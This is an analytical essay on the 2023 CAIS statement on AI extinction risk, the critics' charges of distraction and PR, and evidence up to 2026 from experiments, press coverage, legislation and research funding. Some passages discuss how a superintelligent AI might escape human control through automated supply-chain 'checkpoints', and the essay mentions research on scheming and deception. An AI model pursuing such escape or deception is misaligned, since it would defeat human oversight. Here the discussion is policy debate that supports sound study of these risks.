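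The brief does support CAIS in a way that issue 9 left out. Its lead authors included Gebru and Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, and Narayanan signed it. Hendrycks and Krueger also signed it, about a month before the statement, so the two sides had agreed on policy before they quarrelled. But issue 9 names no critic of the statement, so its readers could not have known that CAIS was borrowing from people who objected to such warnings.

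The agreement also had limits. Richards and colleagues note that restricting the open release of models might help keep a dangerous AI under control, but could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. The two camps also disagreed about licensing. After a Senate hearing in May, Myers West of the AI Now Institute told The Verge that licences could become a "superficial checkbox exercise" for companies that faced no real liability, but CAIS endorsed licensing in issue 12, three weeks after it had written about common solutions. CAIS's reply shows that work on extinction risk need not come at the expense of work on present harms, but three policies that CAIS picked itself cannot show how often the two conflict.

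### The FAccT statement

Researchers who study AI's present harms published their own statement in June, during the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Chicago. VentureBeat counted more than 150 signatories at the time, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The FAccT page later listed more than 250.

The text is five sentences long and doesn't mention extinction. It gives examples of present harms, such as biased algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and points to years of research on how to "design, audit, or resist AI systems". It calls on policymakers to "fully deploy" the tools that already exist. Like the CAIS statement, it names no particular law, which presumably made it easier to sign.

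Gebru, Narayanan and Myers West signed it. So did Krueger and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at the University of Edinburgh who is also on the Center for AI Safety's list. For these two at least, the statements were compatible. Nelson took a similar view, writing on Twitter that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserved urgent attention.

The Center for AI Safety linked to the FAccT statement among the closing items of issue 11. It quoted only the opening, in which the signatories "welcome the growing calls" for AI that protects public interests and fundamental rights. Without the sentences on existing harms and existing tools, the quotation reads almost like an endorsement of CAIS's campaign.

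### The companies' motives

Other critics asked what the companies stood to gain. Matteo Wong (2023) collected much of this criticism in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, published in The Atlantic on 2 June. Bender told him that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful", which helps attract investors. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns against mass surveillance, called the warning "really sophisticated PR".

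The suspicion that such warnings served as marketing predated the statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeats a March remark by its columnist Brian Merchant that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy".

A company can also use a warning to influence its own regulation. The Los Angeles Times recalled that Facebook had asked for regulation and was then given a say in writing the laws. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now and president of the messaging service Signal, told Wong that the doomsday talk and the calls for a new AI agency were "an attempt at regulatory sabotage". She said the companies would shape the agency and leave it with little power.

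Altman's behaviour in May gave the critics some evidence. Days after asking the Senate for regulation, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI rules were too strict. He backed down after protests. The episode is consistent with a company supporting regulation in general but opposing rules that would burden it, though it is evidence about only one company.

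Myers West's best-known remarks on the subject also came before the statement. According to the AI Now Institute, she told the New York Times after Altman's testimony that it was "such an irony" to hear people voice concern about harm while they were rushing to release the systems causing it. She told The Verge that industry figures used talk of human-level AI to "position accountability right out into the future".

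CAIS did not address any of this in issue 9, but Hendrycks had answered part of it in the press. He told Wong that the executives' signatures could reflect genuine concern, and Wong added that Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed. Bender was not persuaded and asked the executives, if they believed it, "why are you still building it?" Hendrycks also criticized the companies, telling Wong that the public needed to end a race in which they put development ahead of safety.

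The strongest reply to the marketing criticism, which CAIS didn't make, is that most of the signatories were academics and few of them had a product to advertise. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, put the number of AI professors who signed at more than 100. Marketing is therefore a poor explanation of why the statement attracted so much support. The statement may still have worked as marketing, because reporters led with the executives and the companies got the publicity whatever the professors had intended. The professors' sincerity also doesn't make it any harder for companies to influence the laws that follow.

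CAIS could at least have addressed the suspicion about its funding. On 30 May the Los Angeles Times reported technology writer Alex Kantrowitz's complaint that the center's funding was opaque, and CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about who funded it. Issue 9, published a week later, did not mention funding.

### Whether extinction is plausible

Yann LeCun of Meta thought the danger was not real. The BBC quoted a tweet in which he said that the most common reaction of AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom is face palming". The BBC did not date the tweet, so its readers could not tell whether he was responding to the statement. His claim was about opinion in the field, and he gave no reason in the tweet to think the danger unreal. The signatures show that many researchers reacted differently, but not which reaction was more common.

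The reason Whittaker gave Wong was that GPT-4 improved on earlier models through "just more data and parameters", without any fundamental change in how such systems work. AI systems have since advanced far beyond GPT-4, but the argument was a poor answer to Hendrycks even then, because he had not claimed that the chatbots of the day posed this danger.

Richards and colleagues made a more careful case that AI does not compete with humans for resources, hunt them or change their environment, which are the ways species have driven others to extinction. Humans supply AI's electricity and chips, governments decide whether to give it weapons, and its carbon emissions are small beside those of construction and transport. They thought a superintelligent AI would presumably realise that it needed people. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, chipmaking and power generation were all automated,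 and people could intervene at each "checkpoint" along the way.

The argument is strongest against the scenario of a sudden takeover. It is less convincing if companies automate production one profitable step at a time, as CAIS predicted in issue 9, because they would then have a reason to pass every checkpoint. A checkpoint is also useful only if somebody is watching for it, which is itself work on extinction risk. Richards and colleagues accept that some of this research should continue and deny only that it deserves to be a global priority.

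Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, approached the question as one of risk management. He first replied to Nature's editorial in a July 2023 preprint, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), and later developed the argument on his own. Price was not neutral, since he had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution carries the heavier burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is such a serious error. He thinks wrongly dismissing the danger from AI would be far worse than wrongly taking it seriously, so he puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

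Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could destroy humanity. Even at those odds, the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 800. He thinks Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be sure that the risk was so small.

Richards and colleagues object to this sort of reasoning by comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If the harm is infinite, any probability above zero could justify almost any sacrifice. Price answers a similar objection by saying that the probabilities experts claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Both sides therefore agree that the probability matters but disagree about what it is. Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue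 AI "extremely unlikely" but give no figure, and a risk well above one in ten million could still fit that description.

Price's argument is a good answer to an editorial calling for the subject to be dropped. It gives less support to the statement, which ranks extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. A risk can be too serious to ignore and still rank well below those two. Richards and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid strike, which has happened before and could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend relatively little on it.

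## Whether extinction warnings drew attention from present harms: evidence to 2026

In 2023, critics offered little evidence that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and CAIS offered little evidence for its reply that society could deal with both. Researchers have since gathered some evidence. The most rigorous evidence is about ordinary citizens, although the critics worried at least as much about legislators and funders.

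### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the distraction argument goes roughly like this:

1. Warnings about extinction win attention, money or political effort for extinction risk.
2. Attention, money and political effort are limited.
3. Some of what extinction risk gains would otherwise have gone to present harms.
4. So present harms get less than they would have got without the warnings.

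Critics tend to leave the third premise unstated. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises their charge as one about "finite resources", namely talent, funding and attention. Finite resources are not enough for the conclusion, because a newspaper that makes room for a story about extinction may drop one about a new phone rather than one about biased hiring software. The conclusion also depends on a comparison with a world in which nobody gave the warnings. Attention to present harms could grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been without them, so rising figures weaken the argument without refuting it.

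Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the fullest philosophical treatment in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They list four effects that critics attribute to extinction talk: more hype and investment, executives dominating the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards future risks, and politicians legislating for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would hurt work on present harms.

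The paper finds most of the links weak. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT explains that better than warnings do. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down danger. And a company that used extinction warnings to distract from present harms would risk frightening politicians into regulating it sooner. The paper concedes that there could be some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to stop a rogue AI.

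Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral. It also supports its claims about politicians with only a few examples. Its main contribution is showing how much the critics had left unproved.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the dispute over resources to a deeper disagreement about whether AI could escape human control. People who think that risk is negligible will regard money spent on it as wasted, wherever the money came from.

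### The public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 citizens: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in writing style from affecting the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and what impact they would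 have.

The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. The last column is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
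| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised it. The only sign of distraction was a 0.42-point fall in that concern in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a real fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. People in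 every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a frightening headline makes people forget about bias and job losses. But participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage. Even the control group had lived through the coverage of 2023. Participants could also rate themselves very concerned about every risk, so they didn't have to choose between risks as the argument about limited attention assumes people must. Hoes told the University of Zurich, for *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the long-term discussion is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title.

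Polls taken around the time of the statement suggest that it changed public feeling very little, which counts against the first premise. Rethink Priorities, whose poll of 2–3 June 2023 found majority agreement with the statement, asked Americans in April and again in June how much they worried about AI's effects on their daily lives. A randomly chosen American in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than one in April; 50 percent would mean no difference.

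Respondents to the same poll estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26 percent, but the median was 15 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent. Many people evidently thought the risk was small but agreed that it should be a priority. Those views are consistent, and close to the position Schneier described when he explained why he signed the statement.

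People who rejected the statement sometimes argued that attention is limited, but they seldom made the AI ethics community's version of that argument. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers 2023), a Rethink Priorities study, found that 36 percent of them thought other priorities were more important, and they mentioned climate change especially often. Another 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction.

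### The press

Extinction was a minor theme in news about AI's dangers. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the negative effects the articles described. Of the 16,312 articles that described negative effects, 50.6 percent covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception. Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 percent and existential risks in 7.24 percent. Environmental harm was the least covered of the six categories, at 1.86 percent. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent compared with 6.8 percent).

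A theme that appeared in one article out of fourteen seems unlikely to have crowded out the rest. But the figures pool almost three years, so they would not show a dip in coverage of present harms during the summer of 2023. They also give a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page. The researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so they probably missed some of the newspapers that legislators read.

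### Lawmakers and safety institutes

Erich Grunewald made the earliest attempt to check the argument against policy and funding, in late 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on it. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and placed himself nearer the extinction-risk side, pointed out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" had risen since the spring. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $570,000 over five years in 2021, and renewed its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR. However, three of the four roundtables on risks at Britain's AI summit in November dealt with subjects related to extinction.

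These data covered only a few months, and foundations can take that long to decide on a single grant. The executive order did not last. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Trump administration began dismantling the Biden policies as obstacles to innovation. That removed protections against present harms, but the purpose was not to prevent extinction.

With Congress stalled, American states wrote most of the new rules. Migineishvili and colleagues analysed the reports of all 18 state committees on AI that had published one. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, a risk mentioned in 48 percent of the academic papers used for comparison. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 percent of the reports. The committees discussed AI's benefits in much more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 gave economic growth as a motive.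 If anything drew their attention from present harms, it was much more likely to be growth than extinction.

Bills and laws show a similar balance. Of the state bills counted in Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), 8.3 percent cover "AI safety" or frontier models (the most advanced ones), compared with 11.7 percent on automated and high-risk decisions, 9.6 percent on employment and 8.8 percent on health. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counts 109 state AI laws enacted in the year to 1 July. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine, which lobbies for startups, also counts close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states and reports that at least a dozen became law.

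Even the laws on catastrophic risk cover harms far short of extinction. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists their thresholds as the creation of weapons of mass destruction, more than a billion dollars of damage, or more than fifty deaths in one incident. Some people therefore complain that the law neglects extinction risk. The legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, objects that existing rules deal piecemeal with matters such as privacy and discrimination and do not treat AI as an existential threat.

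The critics have a better case with Britain's AI Safety Institute. eWeek recalled that when the institute opened in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wrote in a letter, published by the UK Parliament as *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which others were addressing. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's social effects, as one of those experts.

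The new priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, so this was hardly a move from the present to the far future. Kyle told the UK Parliament that the staff had always had these priorities. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and a signatory of the statement, also told Fortune (2025) that its focus "from the start has been on security". If so, the institute had neglected bias since the period when extinction dominated the debate, and the critics can fairly ask whether that was a coincidence. Otherwise, a new government changed the institute's priorities for reasons of national security.

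The word "safety" may have helped draw attention away from present harms. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people often define the field as mainly or exclusively about catastrophic harm. Under that definition, an institute or grant programme for "AI safety" can leave out discrimination even if nobody decided it was unimportant.

### Research and its funding

Research on AI safety has grown much faster than research on AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, where most researchers publish, the share of ethics papers had fallen to 4.2 percent by 2025.

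Silva, a critic of the safety movement, argues that it has overshadowed work on racism in particular. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities, and only 11 percent mention any harm to people or social groups. These results are partly due to Silva's definitions, which put most work on social bias in the ethics category.

The numbers support a modest version of the distraction argument. Ethics research fell relative to safety research but did not shrink in absolute terms, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the extinction warnings. The steepest rise in safety papers, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, followed both the statement and the release of ChatGPT, which gave researchers a new kind of system to study. Little of the growth was in work explicitly about catastrophe. Papers on controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological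 risk totalled 28 in six years. Most of the rest were about how models work internally, how to break their safeguards, or how to train them to behave better, which can also help against present harms.

There is less evidence about money, and some of it is misleading. Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute over $600 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, two years before the statement, which he signed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) misdates the gift to 2024 and cites it as a sign of how far concern about extinction has spread. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) supports the critics better. It points to grant programmes from OpenAI and the AI Security Institute that mainly funded technical work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also notes that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people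 interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Funders who want many papers for their money thus have a reason, unrelated to extinction, to neglect research on people.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still calls the question contested. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result for individuals but leaves open whether the warnings diverted funding, expertise and regulatory attention from present harms. This is a fair reading of the evidence.

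### Whether the warnings mobilised anyone

Some people who take extinction risk seriously now doubt that warning the public about it achieves much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who want to build public pressure for regulation, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling.

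Jobs ranked first among the themes, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Most groups put existential risk last or second-last, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the publicity for the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

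Something has to come last in a forced choice, so the test cannot show that extinction messages have no effect. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single unpopular one lowered the mental health score. Still, the result fits badly with the first premise of the distraction argument, at least for the public. Trippenbach and colleagues also reverse the argument by recommending campaigns on present harms, partly to win support for measures against the worst harms.

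Their review of recent polls also shows broad but shallow concern. About 60 percent of people say they are worried about losing control of AI, a figure that has held steady. But in a June 2025 survey of roughly 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

### The signatories since 2023

The statement's best-known signatories have since disagreed about what to do. Krueger wants a global shutdown, while Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which covers much more than extinction. Silva notes that the report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Engine, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law on catastrophic risk after opposing similar efforts.

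The clearest test came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed when it was released. All three had signed the 2023 statement, which required nothing of their companies, but the proposed ban would have prohibited what OpenAI was openly trying to build.
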